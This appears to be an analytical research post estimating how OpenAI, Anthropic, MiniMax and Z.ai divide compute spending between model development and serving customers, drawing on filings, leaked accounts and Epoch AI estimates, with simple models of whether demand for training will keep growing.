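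If only final runs counted as training, at about $500 million, inference spending would be far ahead instead. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI assumes the model's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, the high ends $1.19 billion, and the geometric midpoints about $390 million.

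GPT-4o, which far more people used, was much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. A developer's spending on final training runs can therefore rise or fall sharply from year to year, depending on when it trains one very large model.

The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's use was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference. Even if Microsoft had spent as much as OpenAI, serving OpenAI's models would have cost $3.6 billion in total, still less than development cost.

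### OpenAI in 2025 and the bill from Microsoft

By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated R&D computing at $8.3 billion, which leaves about $8.4 billion for inference. On these figures, R&D spending rose by two-thirds in a year, while inference spending rose more than fourfold.

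OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have leaked. The writer Ed Zitron reported on them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs.

Close to half of $34 billion is a little under $17 billion. That includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports usually put at 20%, or $2.6 billion. Subtracting it would leave roughly $14 billion for computing from Microsoft. OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, so a total of $17 billion for computing looks about right.

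It is less certain that the split was even. OpenAI paid about $3.8 billion to run inference on Microsoft's cloud in 2024, according to earlier leaked figures that Zitron published in November 2025. That is more than twice the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. The same figures put inference at about $8.7 billion for the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, it would have cost $11.6 billion for the full year, 40% more than the estimate for development.

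If OpenAI spent $3.8 billion on inference in 2024, it still spent more on development, provided the $5 billion figure for development is right. But if the $6.8 billion total is right and only the split was wrong, OpenAI spent $3 billion on development, less than it spent on inference.

Both sets of figures could be accurate if they count different things. Microsoft can see that OpenAI's chips are running a model, but it may not know whether the output goes to a customer or into a training set. A bill for inference could therefore include rollouts, synthetic data and the agents that OpenAI's own researchers use, which all count as development compute. Reinforcement learning grew quickly during 2025, so the development part of the bill may have been large.

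The headline figures from the audited accounts don't show how spending was divided between training and inference. If Microsoft received $14 billion for computing, that could cover $11.6 billion of inference and a little training, or $8.4 billion of inference and much more training. An even split is still a reasonable estimate for 2025, but it could be wrong by several billion dollars, and it is more likely to understate inference than overstate it.

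### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI's split of Anthropic's 2025 spending is based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site, which put training at $4.1 billion. The site gave no figure for inference, so Epoch AI calculated one from the reported gross margin of 40%. With revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin means serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

This method counts the whole cost of revenue as computing, although some of it may have gone to other things, such as customer support. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

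Anthropic's filing implies that the company spent about $7.4 billion on computing in 2025, compared with the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's two figures add up to. According to Sacra, a research firm that profiles technology companies, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.381 billion in the first nine months. For the fourth quarter, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue per dollar of computing as 67 cents in one place and 69 cents in another. Revenue that quarter was $2.04 billion, so either figure implies about $3 billion of computing.

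Development took more spending than serving, however the missing $600 million was split. The ratio of development to serving was about 1.2 if all of it went to serving and about 1.7 if all of it went to development.

### Anthropic's filing

In 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing costs until the third quarter, when costs grew faster. The table combines figures from the filing reported by Sacra, Tully, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some quarterly costs come from subtracting one reported total from another.

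| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $1.47 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 |
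| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

Anthropic inverts the ratio in the last column and calls the result compute efficiency, so its figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 2.08. The expense covers research as well as customers' requests, so this figure doesn't measure the profit margin on serving. It can improve because serving gets cheaper or because research spending grows more slowly than sales. Sacra also warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

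Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of it went to R&D rather than serving, according to Downing's report on the filing.

That result is striking for a company whose revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. For R&D to take more than half of the computing bill, serving had to cost less than $4.47 billion, or 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about 60 cents per dollar in 2025. At that rate, serving would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill. The cost of serving per dollar of revenue must therefore have fallen a good deal, but the total bill alone doesn't show that it fell below 27 cents.

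Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development in 2025, an average of about $2 billion every six months. If development took more than half of its computing bill for the first half of 2026, that spending more than doubled. An increase of this size is quite believable, since OpenAI's total computing budget was due to triple in 2026.

The reported figures for the third quarter do not separate training from inference. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amended filing of 2 November, which added the quarter's unaudited results. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributes the change mainly to a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching donations and to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

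That $5 billion was just over half of the quarter's computing bill, so how Anthropic used it could determine whether serving customers or development was the larger expense. If all of it went to one of them, that one took more than half of the total, regardless of how the rest was spent. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has been securing more computing in response to rapidly growing demand, which suggests that at least part of the $5 billion went to serving customers.

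Knowing where an AI company gets its chips isn't enough to tell what it uses them for. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies. Anthropic could use newly rented chips to serve its models and move older ones to research, or do the reverse.

Training and serving were therefore too close in the third quarter to tell which cost more. Serving would have cost more than training if it took more than 29 cents per dollar of revenue, only slightly above the limit for the first half. Price cuts may have raised the cost of serving per dollar of revenue, because the same computing brings in less money when prices fall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took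 about $600 million off revenue between the second quarter and the third.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, had to publish much more detail. Epoch AI extracted their spending from the listing documents. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

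In their study of final runs, Denain and Wu put MiniMax's development compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Epoch AI's R&D figure is slightly higher, even though it covers only the last nine of those months. The two counts probably include different items, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion that development cost MiniMax several times as much as serving.

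Z.ai's ratio of 20 is so high mostly because the company was selling so little. Its revenue for the half-year was $27 million, and it spent nearly seven times that on R&D computing. Dividing both kinds of spending by revenue makes the companies easier to compare.

| Company and period | Development per dollar of revenue | Serving per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $6.78 | $0.33 |
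| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $2.68 | $0.72 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.35 | $0.49 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.91 | $0.60 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.64 | $0.64 |

Serving costs differ by a factor of about two, while development costs differ by a factor of more than ten. This makes sense, because a company can't earn much from its models without running them, but it can spend investors' money on research long before it has many customers. Young developers therefore tend to have a high ratio of development to serving costs, and the ratio tends to fall as sales catch up. OpenAI's ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.0 in a year.

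MiniMax and Z.ai also have lower serving costs because they publish models, and other businesses that run those models pay for the computing themselves. Worldwide, people may use far more computing to run Z.ai's models than the $9 million would buy.

Both companies were still very small in the period their listing documents cover. Together they spent $325 million on R&D computing, less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on development in 2025. Their ratios are weak evidence of how the industry as a whole divides its chips, but they do confirm that heavy spending on research isn't limited to the two American companies.

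### Where free users' inference goes

A developer's largest accounting choice in this area is where to record the cost of answering users who don't pay. It can include this in the cost of revenue, as it does for paying customers. It can also record it under sales and marketing, since some free users later subscribe. A developer that learns from the conversations might argue for recording some of the cost under R&D.

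Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on computing for paying customers, $2 billion on computing for free users and $6 billion on computing for development. An outsider might estimate serving from the cost of revenue, and development from the computing in the R&D budget. The estimate for serving would be $6 billion if the developer counts free users' computing in the cost of revenue, and $4 billion if it books that computing elsewhere.

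| Where the developer records free use | Gross margin | Apparent serving | Apparent development | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 40% | $6 billion | $6 billion | 1.0 |
| Sales and marketing | 60% | $4 billion | $6 billion | 1.5 |
| Research and development | 60% | $4 billion | $8 billion | 2.0 |

The chips do the same work in all three cases. A company that reports a higher gross margin may have made its models cheaper to run, or it may have stopped counting the cost of free use in that figure.

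OpenAI's products have around a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, so serving free users could easily cost the company billions of dollars. The estimate that GPT-5 took $4 billion of inference in four months includes free users. The 81% of cost of revenue that went to Microsoft would exclude the cost of serving them if OpenAI records it elsewhere, in which case cost of revenue could badly understate what the company spends on inference.

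Anthropic depends less on the general public. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026. If the 40% margin for 2025 left out free users, serving cost more than $2.7 billion. But for serving to cost as much as development, free users would have had to add another $1.4 billion, more than half the cost of serving paying customers, which seems unlikely for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

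Sales through cloud companies can instead lower the estimate for serving. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each of them. If these partners handled 40% of Anthropic's 2025 sales and kept a quarter of that, their share would have been $450 million. If Anthropic included that in its cost of revenue, the computing for serving was closer to $2.25 billion than $2.7 billion.

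### Idle chips, dear chips and leased chips

A company's accounts record all the computing it pays for, including what it doesn't use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them even when seats are empty. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't easily cut its costs if demand is lower than expected. But it can let its researchers use the spare chips, which would raise its development compute without raising its bill.

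The amount of computing a dollar buys also changes over time. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because short-term rental was expensive. If short-term chips cost 50% more than long-term ones, the $5 billion spent on short-term rental bought as much computing as $3.3 billion would have under a long-term contract. Assuming that Anthropic rented nothing at short notice in the second quarter, its computing measured at long-term prices would then have risen by about 48%, close to its revenue growth.

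The next accounts may be harder to compare with these. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like equipment purchases and spread the cost over time. Part of the cost may then appear as interest rather than computing expense, so reported computing costs could fall without Anthropic using fewer chips.

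Anthropic's contractual commitments for future computing came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment. Sacra reports that about half of that falls before 2031 and that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. For comparison, the third quarter's computing expense works out at $39 billion a year. The commitments therefore point to a large increase in computing, but they don't show how it will be split between training and inference, because the company can decide that when the chips arrive.

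Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to make AI companies report how many tokens they process and their revenue and cost per token. Anthropic's filing gives none of these figures. Token volumes would help outsiders estimate serving costs without relying on gross margins, if companies reported cached input separately and gave figures for each model.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 but has not published a split. If it divides the money evenly, as it did in 2025, development and serving would each get $25 billion.

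In its longer forecast, OpenAI expects to spend about $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that is for training, which leaves about $225 billion for inference. Even with a billion users, the company expects to spend almost twice as much on making models as on running them. If its "training" category excludes some research computing, as it did in OpenAI's 2024 documents, the share for development could be even higher.

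The $665 billion is a forecast of spending on computing, though some summaries wrongly describe it as cash burn. Cash burn is the amount a company spends beyond what it takes in, and customers' payments will cover part of the spending on computing. In 2025, revenue covered 38% of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs.

The forecast also assumes that growth will slow. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled in 2026, but if spending starts at $50 billion that year, it has to rise by only about 50% a year to total $665 billion by the end of 2030.

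Forecasts made late in the year have been fairly accurate. OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue for 2025, and its audited figure was $13.07 billion. In December 2025, Anthropic projected $4.5 billion for the year, and it ended up with $4.585 billion. Anthropic's computing costs were about 8% higher than expected from the reported figures.

Forecasting even one year ahead has been much harder. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic's best case for the end of 2026 was $26 billion in annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion, about three times that best case, at the end of October 2026.

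An error like that would mostly affect the forecast for inference, because OpenAI can choose how much to train but not how many customers it will have. It can ration use or raise prices if demand is too high, but a company that wants to grow will usually try to buy more chips. If customers needed twice as much inference as OpenAI expects, and training went to plan, OpenAI would spend a total of $450 billion on inference and $440 billion on training through 2030.

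## Whether demand for training will keep growing

Anyone forecasting demand for training has to choose between the compute used for final training runs and the compute used for development, because the two have lately diverged. In 2025, OpenAI shrank its final training runs while expanding its development compute.

### The largest runs and the best models

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in final training runs for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. In May 2026, it described the trend as four to five times a year, but noted that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, gives 4.3-fold a year for all notable models since 2010, though about half of those models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

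The highest estimate in the database is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier summary by Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By these estimates, the largest known run grew 1.9-fold in 14 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Growth of four to five times a year would have brought it to 2.5–3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Two estimates are weak evidence, since Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend and a developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it, but they are a reason to doubt that the largest runs are growing as fast as before.

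The best models also don't always come from the largest runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, they would have grown 56-fold in that time. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly outperform the best models from competitors.

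### Why GPT-5 took less computing than GPT-4.5

Every numbered GPT model before GPT-5 took more training compute than the one it replaced. Epoch AI uses illustrative figures to explain why GPT-5 probably didn't. With the older methods, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Reasoning methods made post-training so much more effective that the same $2 million could give the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5's actual cost was somewhat less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4.

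OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and perhaps had an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more computing for every rollout, and so for every experiment, and good training tasks take months to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one afterwards.

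The saving on the final run didn't reduce OpenAI's total spending on R&D computing, which still rose by about two-thirds in 2025.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the shift to smaller runs would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably take more computing than GPT-4.5. The prediction was right, since OpenAI called Astra's run its largest so far. OpenAI's pretraining has also been improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger runs could explain this, but so could better data or better methods.

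### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's experience suggests that methods can account for much of a model's capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at most about a tenth of the estimate for Astra and 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Some of these Claude models advanced the frontier.

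Anthropic said that most Claude models in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, but the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

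Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that those improvements now account for most of the growth in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the article, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. But Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

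Both statements can be true if final training runs stop growing while experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning research continue to expand. Anthropic's budget is large enough for this. The company spent more than $4.47 billion on computing for R&D in the first half of 2026. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $140 million and $560 million, so that money would cover about eight such runs at the higher price or more than 30 at the lower.

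Developers may also choose to delay final training runs. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. During a delay like this, the chips can be used for other development work, so development compute would fall only if Anthropic left them idle or used them to serve customers.

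### How fast the developers' fleets are growing

OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three years in a row, and Epoch AI has converted it into chips.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 390,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.74 million |

Power roughly tripled each year. Computing grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

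Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity each at the end of 2026. OpenAI's capacity would roughly triple again, and Anthropic's would grow about fourfold from the roughly 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimates it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its growth will slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

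Spending has grown at similar rates. Josh You calculates that OpenAI's computing bill has risen about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These totals include serving, so spending on development may have grown more slowly than the totals. At OpenAI it clearly did in 2025, when spending on inference more than quadrupled. Anthropic's figures don't show whether development or serving grew faster. Compared with an average half-year in 2025, its spending in the first half of 2026 was at least 2.2 times as high for development and at most 3.3 times as high for serving.

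### Whether better algorithms reduce demand

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that only wanted to match its current model could do so next year with a sixth of the computing, and in three years with 1/216. On its face, this is a strong argument that demand for training will fall.

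Whether it does depends on what a better model is worth. Amodei's view that the benefits of training grow with the logarithm of the computing gives a convenient case to work through. Let C be the computing a developer buys, p its price, and A the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, so that A × C measures what the computing achieves. The constant k is the money value of a given proportional improvement. The developer wants to maximise:

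Value − cost = k × ln(A × C) − p × C

One more unit of computing adds k ÷ C to the value and p to the cost. The developer should keep buying until the two are equal, which gives:

C = k ÷ p

The result no longer contains A, so if algorithms become six times as efficient, the developer buys exactly as much computing as before and gets a better model. If the benefit of additional computing shrinks more slowly than the logarithm implies, the developer buys more. If the benefits level off because the model is already good enough, the developer buys less and saves the money.

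Demand for training will quite likely level off for narrow jobs. A company that needs a model to sort invoices has little use for a sixfold gain once the invoices are sorted correctly. Frontier developers have more reason to keep training, because others catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A frontier developer that used its efficiency gains only to spend less on training would soon be selling models no better than those customers could download.

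The record so far fits the frontier case. Algorithms improved severalfold a year while the largest runs grew four- to fivefold, and OpenAI raised its R&D budget in the same year that it found a much cheaper way to train. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern for AI computing in general, with use rising faster than unit costs fall, so total spending climbs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. This evidence doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, since the market was growing quickly anyway. A larger market means a larger k in the formula, which alone would raise demand for training.

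Research computing has its own reason to grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the computing available for experiments:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI agents quadruple the effective amount of labour but computing stays the same, progress speeds up only 2.1-fold, because researchers and agents have more ideas than they can test. An extra unit of computing is then worth 2.1 times as much as before. If the developer also quadruples its R&D computing, progress speeds up fourfold.

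METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half after accounting for the extra computing a sensible developer would have bought in response. The exponents in Tadepalli's formula are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on that formula. That result would be weaker if agents also learned to test ideas with smaller experiments. Still, it seems right that a developer has more reason to pay for experiments if AI makes researchers more productive. The tokens the agents use are also development compute.

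### What customers' payments can support

A developer may want more training than it can pay for. Let R be its revenue and m its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Then:

Serving = (1 − m) × R

Gross profit = m × R

Without outside money, development compute can't cost more than the gross profit. Dividing one line by the other gives the limit:

Development ÷ serving ≤ m ÷ (1 − m)

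At a gross margin of 40%, a developer can spend at most 67 cents on development for every dollar it spends on serving. At 60%, it can spend up to $1.50. Development spending can equal serving spending only if the margin is at least 50%.

Salaries, marketing and other costs come out of the same gross profit, while investors add to it. If other costs take a share c of revenue, and investors put in an amount equal to a share i, the limit becomes:

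Development ÷ serving ≤ (m − c + i) ÷ (1 − m)

| Case | Limit at 40% margin | Limit at 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No other costs, no outside money | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Other costs of 20% of revenue | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus outside money of 30% of revenue | 0.83 | 1.75 |

Anthropic's estimated ratio for 2025, about 1.5, was far above what its revenue could support. It made $1.8 billion of gross profit, a 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, but spent $4.1 billion on development compute. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year before interest, tax and depreciation. That loss equals the $2.3 billion of development compute that gross profit didn't cover plus $2.9 billion of other costs.

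OpenAI depended on investors even more. Its audited costs of $34 billion included roughly $17 billion for things other than computing, which was more than its revenue of $13 billion. Some of that $17 billion was probably pay in shares, which uses no cash, but on these accounts its customers' payments would not have covered any development.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million, so it could have spent almost another $1 billion on development before needing outside money. By the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter and attributes it largely to computing. If the operating loss already includes the cost of computing, that explanation can't be right, and nearly all of the difference between the two losses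 must come from items outside normal operations.

A developer at its limit also can't increase spending on development faster than spending on serving if its gross margin stays constant and its other costs and outside funding stay in proportion to revenue. Cheaper inference can loosen this restriction by raising the margin, which leaves more money for training. For example, if revenue quadruples while the margin rises from 40% to 60%, serving costs grow only 2.7-fold, but gross profit grows sixfold.

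Investors are in effect lending against future sales. A developer with a 40% gross margin whose revenue will triple by next year can expect next year's gross profit to be twice what it now spends on serving. Investors who believe the forecast may let it spend that much on development today. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to justify their confidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. When growth slows, investors will have less reason to fund this extra spending, and development will have to fall back towards what current customers can support.

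### Chips, power and capital

More spending on training helps only if manufacturers can supply the chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI found that the main limits on production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Memory's share of the cost of AI chips' components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

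A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to run, according to the same page. At that price, expanding OpenAI's computing from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 would cost about $384 billion in construction and equipment. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so cloud companies and their lenders would initially pay much of that.

The largest cloud and internet companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of them together would be investing more cash than their operations brought in. They could borrow or sell shares to keep growing, but current income alone would not cover it.

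For a few years, the two leading developers can expand their computing faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. They had about 15 to 20% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, where their computing quadruples each year and the world's triples, they would have about 80% within five years. Once they can't increase their share much further, their growth has to match the world's. Continued fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Investment would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

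Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier developers from growing. Even if that is true for the next year or two, financing may limit them later. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models, and that long-term contracts cover little of it. Its payments for computing, however, are largely fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing on top of the $895.4 billion.

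If sales fell short and Anthropic gave the spare chips to its researchers, training would take a larger share of its computing until the company ran out of money or renegotiated its contracts.

If investment stopped growing, training would still continue. Developers would keep adding new chips to their old ones for some years, and each generation of chips does more computing per dollar. They could also keep creating new models with a fixed number of chips.

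### Research or paying customers

Chips are scarce at the moment. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record investment wasn't enough to meet demand for computing. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% during the year.

Scarcity makes research more expensive than its rent suggests. If a developer can get as many chips as it wants, an hour of experiments on a $2 chip costs $2. If it can't, and customers are waiting, the same hour costs the sales it could have brought in:

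Lost revenue per chip-hour = rent ÷ (1 − m)

If computing is the whole cost of serving, $2 of it brings in $3.33 of revenue at a 40% margin and $5 at 60%. A high margin therefore gives the developer more money for research, but also a stronger reason to use the next available chip to serve customers.

xAI found a buyer for chips it had built for its own use. It agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI evidently expected more from the rent than from using the chips for its own models. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this capacity it uses for training.

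When customers and researchers compete for the same computing, customers probably get it more often in the short run. An experiment can wait until night or next month, but a customer whose requests fail may go to a competitor. The developer can't keep putting research off for a year or more, though, because it would lose those same customers to a competitor's better model.

Faster chips also ease the competition for computing. The growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that each unit of computing could handle about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year before. If demand for that work tripled, serving it would take only about 1.7 times as much computing. Development also benefits, but less, because it includes both rollouts and pretraining, and only rollouts are the same kind of work.

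### Three years of unequal growth

Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose a developer divides its computing equally between development and serving, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. If development then multiplies by a each year and serving by b, development's share after n years is:

aⁿ ÷ (aⁿ + bⁿ)

If development doubles each year and serving triples, the share after three years is 8 ÷ (8 + 27), or 23%.

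| Development, per year | Serving, per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total computing after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 40% | 31% | 23% | 17.5× |
| 2.5× | 3× | 45% | 41% | 37% | 21× |
| 3× | 3× | 50% | 50% | 50% | 27× |
| 3× | 2× | 60% | 69% | 77% | 17.5× |

OpenAI's growth rates for 2025 would give a more extreme result than any of these, but inference can't keep growing that fast for three more years. It did so in 2025 partly because it started from a low base. If R&D computing kept growing 1.7-fold a year and inference 4.7-fold, R&D's share would fall below 5% after three years, and OpenAI's total bill would rise from $17 billion in 2025 to about $900 billion in 2028. That is close to what the largest cloud and internet companies together expect to invest in 2027.

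The first two rows seem the most realistic for the next few years. In them, total computing grows 2.6- to 2.8-fold a year, about as fast as the world's chip supply has been growing and slower than the leading developers' computing has grown. Serving has the advantage while chips are scarce, and OpenAI's spending shifted towards it in 2025. Development is unlikely to fall far behind, because research computing becomes more valuable as AI speeds up research and because higher margins can pay for it. Anthropic's accounts show that most of its computing still went to R&D in early 2026, which points to the second row rather than the first. OpenAI forecasts that training will cost almost twice as much as inference through 2030, which would require development to grow faster than either row assumes.

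These rates describe development compute. Final training runs may grow more slowly, as the estimates for Grok 4 and Astra suggest, and many frontier models may stay near 10²⁶ FLOP. Even in the first row, where training's share falls to 23%, development compute would grow eightfold in three years.
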